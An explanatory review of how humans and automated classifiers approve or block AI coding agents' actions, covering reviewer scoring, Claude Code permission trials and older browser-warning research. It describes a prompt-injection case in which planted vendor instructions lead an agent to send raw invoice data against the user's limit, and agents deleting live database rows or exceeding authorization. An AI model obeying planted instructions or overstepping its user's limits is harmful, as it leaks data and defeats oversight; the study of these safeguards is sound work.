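# Voice, text and diff interfaces for human approval of AI agent actions

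## What an approval is and how its quality is scored

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and buying things. Many agents stop before some of these actions and ask a person to accept or refuse them. The request is an approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the reviewer. This arrangement is often called keeping a "human in the loop". The reviewer is usually also the person who gave the agent its task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this double role among the reasons why overseeing agents is hard.

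A voice assistant asks for approval aloud, while a coding agent prints a line of text and waits for a keystroke. Some tools show a log of the agent's steps, and others show a diff, which marks what an action would add, remove or change. Whether the form of the prompt affects how many harmful actions people stop is an open question, because no published study appears to have presented the same agent actions to reviewers by voice, as text and as a diff. The available evidence consists of partial comparisons from some trials with agents and a good deal of older work on browsers, hospitals, cockpits and airport security.

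### One request in four forms

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and tells it that the outside auditor may receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approves of the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would give the auditor the raw data that the user ruled out.

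The same request could reach the reviewer in any of these ways:

- a spoken question: "Shall I send the report to the auditor?"
- a one-line text prompt, "Send report.csv to auditor?", above two buttons
- a full log of the agent's steps in order of time, with a line somewhere in the middle recording that the agent selected raw rows
- a diff that compares what the auditor holds now with what the auditor would hold afterwards, with a few hundred invoice rows marked as new

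A reviewer who remembers the words "summary totals only" would probably object to the diff but approve the spoken request. The requests differ in more than one way, so this does not show that diffs work better than speech.

Modality is the form in which a request reaches the reviewer: speech, text, picture or live view, or diff. It is separate from the facts shown, their arrangement, and timing, which covers when and how often the agent asks. The spoken question above leaves out the raw rows, but speech could also convey that the file holds invoice rows and that the user asked for totals. The log contains the damning fact, but the reviewer has to connect an early step with the final one to notice it. A reviewer may also read the same prompt differently if it is the sixtieth of the day rather than the first.

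Two studies have separated some of these factors. Hossain and colleagues built four approval screens. The first gives a short description of the action, the second adds the exact details of the call, and the third adds the user's original instruction and a complete log. The fourth holds the same facts as the log but combines the relevant ones into a single statement of what the action would do. Any difference in results between the third and fourth screens must therefore come from how the facts are arranged. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) isolates timing. One group of participants ruled on every action, another ruled only on actions that an automatic system referred to them, and a third wrote rules in advance and then handled whatever the rules referred back. All three groups read the same plain-language descriptions. Both studies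 used only on-screen text, so neither measures the effect of modality.

Commercial products vary a great deal just in when they ask for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five of them in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and they found no way to turn this off. In its agent mode, which drives a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for the browser. A comparison of two products would mix such differences with any effect of wording or layout.

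### Why the approval rate is uninformative

The easiest number to collect is the share of requests that people approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. It also says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which greatly weakens the inference, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

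Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and two reviewers each approve 970 and refuse 30. The first refuses at random and catches 0.3 harmful actions on average. The second refuses all 10 harmful actions and 20 harmless ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, even though the first is worthless as a safeguard.

Differences between approval rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of permission prompts, and takes this as evidence that they scrutinize plans more closely. That may well be right, but people also reject harmless plans because they want the work done another way. Hospitals have the opposite problem, because clinicians dismiss most of their software's warnings, which can be mistaken for inattention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership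 and Governance Capacity* warns against interpreting overrides this way, because the warning may have been a duplicate or the clinician may have known of a good exception.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is hardly a better measure. In the example above, the careful reviewer makes 980 correct decisions out of 1,000, while a reviewer who approved everything without looking would make 990.

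### Catch rate, false refusal rate and prevalence

Any useful score has to treat harmful and harmless proposed actions separately. The catch rate, H, is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate, F, is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. Prevalence is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful, which is 1% in the example. The random reviewer has H = 3% and F = 3%, while the careful reviewer has H = 100% and F = 20/990, or about 2%.

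Neither rate is very informative without the other. Hossain and colleagues report both because an interface can cut unsafe approvals simply by making reviewers reject everything. Prevalence matters too, since it affects the share of refusals that stop harm. Only a third of the careful reviewer's 30 refusals do, and the share would be smaller at a lower prevalence. Low prevalence may also change how reviewers behave, since there is evidence that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Half of the proposals in the study by Hossain and colleagues were malicious, which makes measurement easier but is very unlike ordinary work.

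### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, turns H and F into two other numbers that are easier to interpret. It supposes that each request arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful requests arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer refuses whenever suspicion passes a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of their spread. The threshold, c, is where the cut-off for refusing lies relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas, which assume that both groups follow bell curves of equal width:

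d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is roughly 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is roughly −1.

Suppose a hypothetical reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions and refuses 5% of harmless ones. Then z(0.60) = 0.25 and z(0.05) = −1.64, which gives d′ = 1.90 and c = 0.70. If the threshold c rises to 1.5 while d′ stays the same, the catch rate drops to 29% and the false refusal rate to 0.7%. The reviewer can still tell harmful actions from harmless ones just as well, but needs stronger evidence of harm before refusing.

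In scoring approvals, a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to refuse, and a high c means they approve nearly everything. This can be confusing because Dong and colleagues use c to study whether AI models decide to act, so a positive value in their work means the model is reluctant to act.

The two reviewers with identical approval rates now look like this:

| Reviewer | Approves | H | F | d′ | c |
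|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 30 at random | 97% | 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.88 |
| Refuses all 10 harmful and 20 harmless | 97% | 100% | 2% | 3.7 | 0.18 |

The second row needed a correction because z(H) is infinite when a reviewer catches every harmful item, which happens often when a test contains only a few. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same method to people checking AI-assisted work, uses a standard correction that adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of harmful items, and adjusts false refusals the same way. Ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11. With so few harmful items, the resulting d′ is still a rough figure.

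The method has been used on related problems. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* used d′ to score how well people told safe emails from fraudulent ones in a set of 40. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the method to human oversight of AI. Results from Dong and colleagues show how a single accuracy figure can hide opposite errors. On a test of when to use a tool, two language models scored 0.65 and 0.64 on accuracy averaged over the cases that needed the tool and those that did not. One model hardly ever used the tool, even when it was needed, while the other used it on most questions, including many that did not need it.

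How suspicious ought a reviewer to be? It depends on prevalence and on what is at stake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule for the best threshold, which in the terms of approvals says: refuse when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one, where

β = (share harmless ÷ share harmful) × (stakes of a harmless request ÷ stakes of a harmful one)

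The stakes of a request are the value of judging it correctly plus the loss from judging it wrongly. When 1% of requests are harmful, the first ratio, of harmless to harmful requests, is 99. If the stakes were the same for both kinds of request, the invented reviewer with d′ = 1.90 would do best with a threshold of about 2.4, and would catch only 7% of harmful actions. If the stakes were 99 times higher for a harmful request than for a harmless one, the best threshold would be zero, and the same reviewer would catch 83% of harmful actions and refuse 17% of harmless requests. A high threshold is therefore not in itself a sign of carelessness, but it is a fault when it is too high for the stakes.

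All of these scores count each harmful action once, whether it overwrites a scratch file or leaks a customer database, so a reviewer could catch nine errors out of ten and miss the only one that mattered. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) instead judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Dong and colleagues point out that a threshold estimated from items with yes-or-no labels also depends on the mix of items in the test, so values of c from different studies are not directly comparable.

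### Scoring reviewers in real work

Researchers can calculate a catch rate in an experiment because they wrote the harmful requests. In real use, nobody has a list of which requests are harmful, so the rate can't be calculated. One remedy is the planted test, a harmless imitation of a harmful request slipped into ordinary work to see whether the reviewer refuses it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests for firms that claim a human approves their agents' actions, with the test action blocked before it can do anything. If the approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the firm's policy states.

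Mitchell and colleagues also propose signs that are easier to measure, such as review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same, or that doesn't rise as the agent's work gets more complicated. These signs are suggestive at best, because reviewers also get faster with experience. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to score well.

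### Stated confidence and the Brier score

Asking reviewers how sure they are cannot replace testing whether they catch defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked through programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many had carried out checks, but these were too generic to reveal the fault.

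The Brier score measures how well confidence matches results. After each decision, the reviewer states a probability, p, that the decision was right. The outcome, o, is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the score is the average of (p − o)² over all decisions. Lower is better. A reviewer who says 90% scores 0.01 if the decision was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

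A reviewer can get a better (lower) Brier score by being right more often, without judging their own accuracy any better. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence scores 0.16, and one who is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.09. Both reviewers' confidence exactly matches their accuracy.

### Habituation, alert fatigue and automation bias

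Three terms recur in explanations of why reviewers approve what they should refuse.

Habituation is paying less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly. The standard scientific definition, which *Habituation to pain* takes from Rankin and colleagues, is a decline in response caused by repeated stimulation rather than by tired senses or muscles.

Alert fatigue is ignoring or overriding warnings because there are too many of them or because most are irrelevant. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) calls the concept poorly defined and distinguishes two meanings. One is information overload, which leaves no time to sort the useful from the useless, and the other is desensitization, which is close to habituation.

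Automation bias is accepting a machine's proposal instead of checking for oneself. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, covers errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a machine's mistaken advice.

These do not each correspond to just one of the two scores. Habituation, for instance, can lower measured sensitivity as well as raise the threshold. Suppose a reviewer who reads every prompt properly catches 90% of harmful actions and refuses 5% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2.9 and a c of 0.2. If the same reviewer reads only half the prompts and approves the rest unread, the overall rates fall to 45% and 2.5%, d′ falls to 1.8 and c rises to 1.0. Both scores change because of inattention, even though the reviewer's judgment of the prompts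 they did read is the same.

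## Text permission prompts in Claude Code

Much of the evidence on how people answer an agent's text prompts comes from one product, Claude Code, and most of that evidence comes from its maker, Anthropic. Claude Code is a coding agent that runs in a terminal or a code editor. In manual mode, it stops to ask for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

### What the developer sees

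Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, part of the product's manual, reproduces a prompt for a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. The prompt has a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, npm test. Below them is the question "Do you want to proceed?" with four possible answers:

- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way
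- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model decides instead of the developer
- no

Three of the four answers approve the command, and two of those also reduce the number of later prompts. "Don't ask again" applies permanently in that code repository for a shell command, but only until the session ends for file edits. Refusing can be more disruptive than approving, because a plain "no" normally stops the agent's turn, although the agent continues if the developer types a reason.

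A developer can judge `npm test` in a second, but has to work out what a longer command will do, whether it has the right target and whether it goes beyond the task. The prompt for a shell command shows the exact command but not the developer's original request or a list of what would change, so it resembles the second of the four screens that Hossain and colleagues built.

The agent also supplies the description. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that the company removes such descriptions, and all other prose the agent writes, from the input to its automated check so that the agent's wording cannot lead to a bad decision, but the human reviewer still sees the descriptions.

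### The trial with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a trial of this kind of prompt. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

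Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the sampling error in their catch rate is about two percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the result.

Testers were also less likely to refuse dangerous commands later in a session, refusing about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Repetition is a likely cause, since it also dulls attention to other kinds of warning. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. If the testers who clicked through fastest also saw the most prompts, some of the decline is due to differences between testers rather than repetition. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

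Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding human review to the check would therefore have raised the share stopped by 0.6 percentage points.

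The testers tended to miss the same commands as the check, so the gain is even smaller than their low catch rate would suggest. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The order of the two reviews also matters. If the testers had been able to overrule the check, 800 of the 937 blocked commands would have gone ahead. Claude Code does return some decisions to the user. After a block, the agent may ask the user directly, and manual prompts resume after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A developer who has just seen several blocks has a reason to be suspicious, which the testers did not have, but the trial did not cover that situation.

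### Sensitivity or threshold?

Anthropic gives no false refusal rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′) or threshold (c). Different assumed rates give very different estimates. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rejection rate in ordinary use, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. If they refused only 0.5%, their d′ was about 1.5 and their c about 1.8. If they refused 13.6% of all prompts, harmless or dangerous, they could not tell dangerous commands from safe ones at all.

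In the middle case, the testers' main problem would be a high threshold. With the same d′ of 1.5 and a threshold of zero, they would catch about 77% of dangerous commands but also refuse 23% of harmless ones. That is hardly workable for someone who answers dozens of prompts a day.

The same 13.6% could also arise if about one in seven testers read the prompt properly and the rest did not read it. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the results cannot show whether a few testers were careful or all of them were slightly careful. This matters because a company could select careful reviewers for sensitive work if they exist.

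### Approvals and rejected plans in ordinary use

The approval rate that Anthropic reported rose from 93% in March to 97% in August. The company does not explain the rise, and the two figures may cover different users. Both count only the prompts that people still received, and many users had turned off a large share of their prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned on the mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks skipped. Better wording or layout would not affect those sessions unless it persuaded people to turn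 the prompts back on.

Claude Code's "don't ask again" option turns one approval into a lasting rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, advises designers not to treat even repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions. The gap may partly reflect people who simply want the work done another way. Rejecting a plan also discards little work, because the agent has not started carrying it out.

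*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers that indicates how common such disagreement is. Asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These answers concern interruptions in general, not plans, but they suggest that disagreement about the work is a more common reason to object than danger. The 39% is good evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't show what share of harmful plans the same reviewers would refuse.

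### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was rated production level or worse, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%, and there was a gap at every level of severity.

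However, users chose their own mode, and probably chose manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many developers do the same, manual sessions will contain more production-level harm even if manual review works well, because most production work happens in them.

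The rates also depend on how many sessions the pipeline flags in each mode, which Anthropic does not publish. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto sessions, and the order would reverse.

Reviewers may never have seen some of the harmful actions in manual sessions. Manual mode keeps broad rules, such as one that allows all Python programs, so a harmful script can run without a prompt. Auto mode sets such rules aside. Part of the gap could therefore come from the rules people had written rather than how they answered prompts. The comparison fits Anthropic's view that auto mode is safer in practice, but it provides little evidence of how well people review the requests they do see.

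### Can people review agent actions?

The trial's result is bad enough that the permission prompt, as most people use it, deserves little trust as a safeguard. It does not follow that people cannot vet an agent's actions.

The testers were not working on their own code. A command that would wipe a developer's laptop does no lasting damage in an environment built for a study, so a tester who realized this had little reason to refuse. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. The trial measured neither effect. Research on oversight generally has this problem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of the empirical work consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, scored with proxy measures.

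Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about their real work, and 64% said that they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, so developers who are careful with code do not seem to be much more careful with actions. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types.

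For any single type of action, though, only a minority said they often did this, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. These figures are self-reported, and people may have overstated how careful they are. Even so, they suggest that attention varies with the type of action. Swapping one command per tester could not show this.

Anthropic also tried only one interface, which showed people a description and a command in a long series of similar prompts. The trial cannot show how they would respond to a diff, a spoken request or one of the richer text screens that Hossain and colleagues tested. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command came with an accurate description. A reviewer who sees "Run the test suite" above a command that deletes files faces a different problem from one who sees "Delete all files". The dangerous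 command may have been harder to catch because it appeared among dozens of safe ones, as it would in real work.

Finally, Anthropic ran the comparison and sells the product that did better in it. The company has an interest in agents that need less supervision, and Vorwerck advertises on its blog that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic did publish the counts for the overlap, so readers can check its arithmetic. Publishing the list of commands and the testers' answers to harmless prompts would be even more useful.

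### How good is the automated check?

The check is a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. A fast first stage lets most actions through, and a slower second stage reasons about the rest. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic said at the time that the check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

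For its August announcement, Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The result is impressive for the product but provides little evidence about the check, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it.

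The programmer Simon Willison responded the next day. He accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running the tests. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

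Two independent groups have tested the check on less obvious cases, and it did much worse. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests such as "cancel my stale jobs", some of them deliberately vague about which jobs, files or services the agent could touch. The version of the check available that spring missed 81% of unauthorized actions. One cause was that the check does not examine edits to files inside the project, which made up 37% of the agents' changes. Among the actions it did examine, it still missed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the authorized ones, which gives a d′ of about zero, no better than guessing. Ji and colleagues emphasize that their stress test is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary use.

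Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks in November with a newer version (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 unauthorized actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. The equivalent check in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 unauthorized actions, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35.

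Looking for the reason, Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rate of Claude Code's check fell from 67% to 8%, and its false refusal rate fell from 42% to 2%. Its d′ rose from roughly zero to 3.4.

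The figures for Claude Code come from only 24 unauthorized actions. The check was also inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of these actions in three runs with the same requests. Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, unlike those that real users often give.

These results change how to interpret the 89% from Anthropic's trial, where the commands were clearly dangerous and the check could recognize them with little information about the task. The unauthorized actions in the 128 benchmark tasks, which both groups of researchers used, looked routine and were wrong only because they went against what the user meant. A developer who set the task has information the check lacks, such as whose files should be deleted. The testers in Anthropic's trial could not use that advantage because they had no projects of their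 own to protect, and neither group of researchers asked people to review the benchmark's actions.

The advantage is also lost if the prompt leaves out a fact the developer needs. A command that cancels a job by its number does not show whose job it is, so the developer would approve it as readily as the check does. In such cases, whether human review adds anything could depend on what the prompt shows.

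### Moving the check or supporting the reviewer

Anthropic concluded from its evidence that routine approval should move from people to the classifier. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the default on every plan in recent versions of Claude Code for the terminal and VS Code. The guide still suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and a few actions, such as deleting critical system folders, normally need a person's approval in every mode.

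Mitchell and colleagues agree that the present prompts fail but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," because catching an agent's rare mistakes takes attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and skill in the work itself, and all three decline when people only watch a machine work. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may make this worse if they train agents on users' approvals, since approvals from tired reviewers reward plans that are easy to skim.

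They want developers and employers to redesign the job around the reviewer. Developers could ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's proposal, and could group related actions into one diff instead of asking about each separately. Employers could plant known errors to test attention, schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and keep the reviewer separate from whoever benefits when the work is approved. They consider better tools necessary but not sufficient, because tools cannot prevent the fatigue of a long session or make up for a reviewer who does not understand the work.

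Their position paper does not test this package on people who approve agents' actions. Much of its evidence of declining skill comes from other uses of AI and from older kinds of automation. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial fits their account of fatigue, but a decline within one session is not evidence that people lose skills over months.

More demanding prompts could also push users towards skipping the checks altogether, unless there were far fewer prompts. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and Claude Code's users can already turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks.

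The two positions overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, for properties that can be verified without human judgment, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. They disagree about whether people who rarely review anything else will review those changes well. Anthropic's trial cannot settle this, because it tested people only on a long series of routine prompts, which both sides want to eliminate.

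## Browser warnings and hospital alerts

The testers in Anthropic's trial refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early in one. Designers of browsers, phones and hospital software faced the same problem years before coding agents existed. Researchers have since studied it with real users, over weeks of use and with changes to the design. Their studies show how quickly people stop paying attention to a repeated prompt and what slows that decline. Nearly all of this evidence concerns text on a screen, so it can't be used to rank text against speech or diffs.

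### How people answer real browser warnings

By 2013, laboratory studies had given browser warnings a reputation for being useless. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing. The browsers recorded whether each user left or clicked through to the page. Malware warnings appear for sites that could infect the computer, phishing warnings for sites that imitate others to steal passwords, and certificate warnings for sites whose identity the browser could not verify.

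| Warning | Clicked through, Firefox | Clicked through, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all malware and phishing warnings are correct, so the share of users who turned back is close to a catch rate. It ranges from 77% to 93%, which is evidence against the view that people ignore all warnings. It is also far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's trial, but the two tasks differ. A browser shows a malware warning only when there is reason to believe a site is dangerous, and the danger is described in large type. A permission prompt looks much the same whether the command is safe or destructive.

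Certificate warnings are closer to permission prompts because many are false alarms caused by badly configured servers. Clicking through one isn't necessarily careless, so the gap between the browsers' click-through rates is a poor measure of which design protects people better. Akhawe and Felt found several reasons for the gap that have little to do with wording or layout. Chrome blocked some important sites outright where Firefox showed a warning, which could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so it didn't repeat the warning each time a user returned to a site. Someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Firefox's picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title probably contributed to the gap too, but the size of their effect can't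 be determined from these data.

Firefox users had to click three times to get past a certificate warning, and Chrome users only once. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks mattered. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users got past theirs more often. In Firefox, 85% of the users who reached the last certificate dialog confirmed. People may decide once, when they see the warning, and find any further clicks a nuisance.

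Where the facts appear seems to matter more. Chrome showed the specific fault in the main text of its certificate warning, and click-through ranged from 57% for an expired certificate to 82% for one from an unrecognized issuer. Firefox showed the fault only in its last dialog, where people confirmed at nearly the same rate whatever the fault was. Users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of certificate warnings. If an approval prompt puts the decisive fact behind a "details" link, few people are likely to see it.

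There were also signs of habituation. An unrecognized issuer was the most common certificate error in Chrome, and people clicked through that warning fastest. About half of those who clicked through did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Part of the difference may be that an expired certificate surprises people more, because the site used to work.

Anthropic's hired testers, who had nothing of their own at stake, may have approved more actions than developers would on their own machines. In an earlier laboratory study, 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox certificate warning, while only 33% of real users in the field data dismissed a very similar one. More than 40% of the laboratory participants said that the setting had influenced them. Technical skill does not guarantee caution, however. Linux users clicked through Firefox's phishing warning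 35% of the time, compared with 9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing.

### Attention without understanding

Android's early permission screens were more like an agent's approval prompt than malware warnings are. Before installing any app, the user saw a list of what it could do and had to accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and watched 25 others choose and install apps on their own phones.

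Only 17% of each group looked at the permissions. In the observed group, another 42% knew the list existed but did not look at it, and the remaining 42% had never noticed it. Three people said they had stopped reading the lists. Around 90% of apps displayed one, so the list did little to distinguish dangerous apps from the rest.

Many of those who did read the list would have misunderstood it. Felt and colleagues gave the survey group three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and only 3% of respondents got all three right. The permission that let an app place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as gave the correct answer. Respondents who said they had looked at permissions did better than the others, but still averaged only 30%.

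People therefore need to understand a prompt as well as look at it. A brighter prompt will not help a developer who, like these Android users, reads carefully but doesn't understand the shell command being approved. Still, the permission screens were of some use, since one in five of the observed participants could describe a specific occasion when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

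### Habituation and warnings that change

People quickly habituate to security warnings. In 2014, Anderson, Vance and colleagues showed people repeated images of warnings in a brain scanner and found that activity in the visual processing centers dropped sharply. They concluded that people tune out warnings because of how the brain works, not because they are lazy. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues reported a dramatic drop after only the second exposure. They also found that "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time, held attention better.

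People may need less effort to recognize something familiar, so less activity in the visual centers does not prove that they will make worse decisions. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, therefore ran two longer experiments, one on attention and one on behavior.

In the experiment on attention, 15 people lay in a scanner on five consecutive days and rated the severity of warnings while a camera tracked their eyes. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied in appearance, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Attention fell within each day and across the week, and recovered only partly overnight. It fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

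The behavioral experiment is more useful for judging approvals. Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. A permission screen appeared before each installation. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to do one of four things, such as delete their photos or charge their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on the list before they began, so they understood which apps to reject. The 102 students who stayed for at least half of the days saw 7,248 permission screens, of which 2,695 were risky.

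At the start, both groups rejected 87% of risky apps. After three weeks, the group with an unchanging screen rejected 55%, while the group whose screen kept changing rejected 76%. In the statistical model, each additional screen cut the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% for the unchanging design and 1.2% for the changing one. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejection, though that estimate is imprecise.

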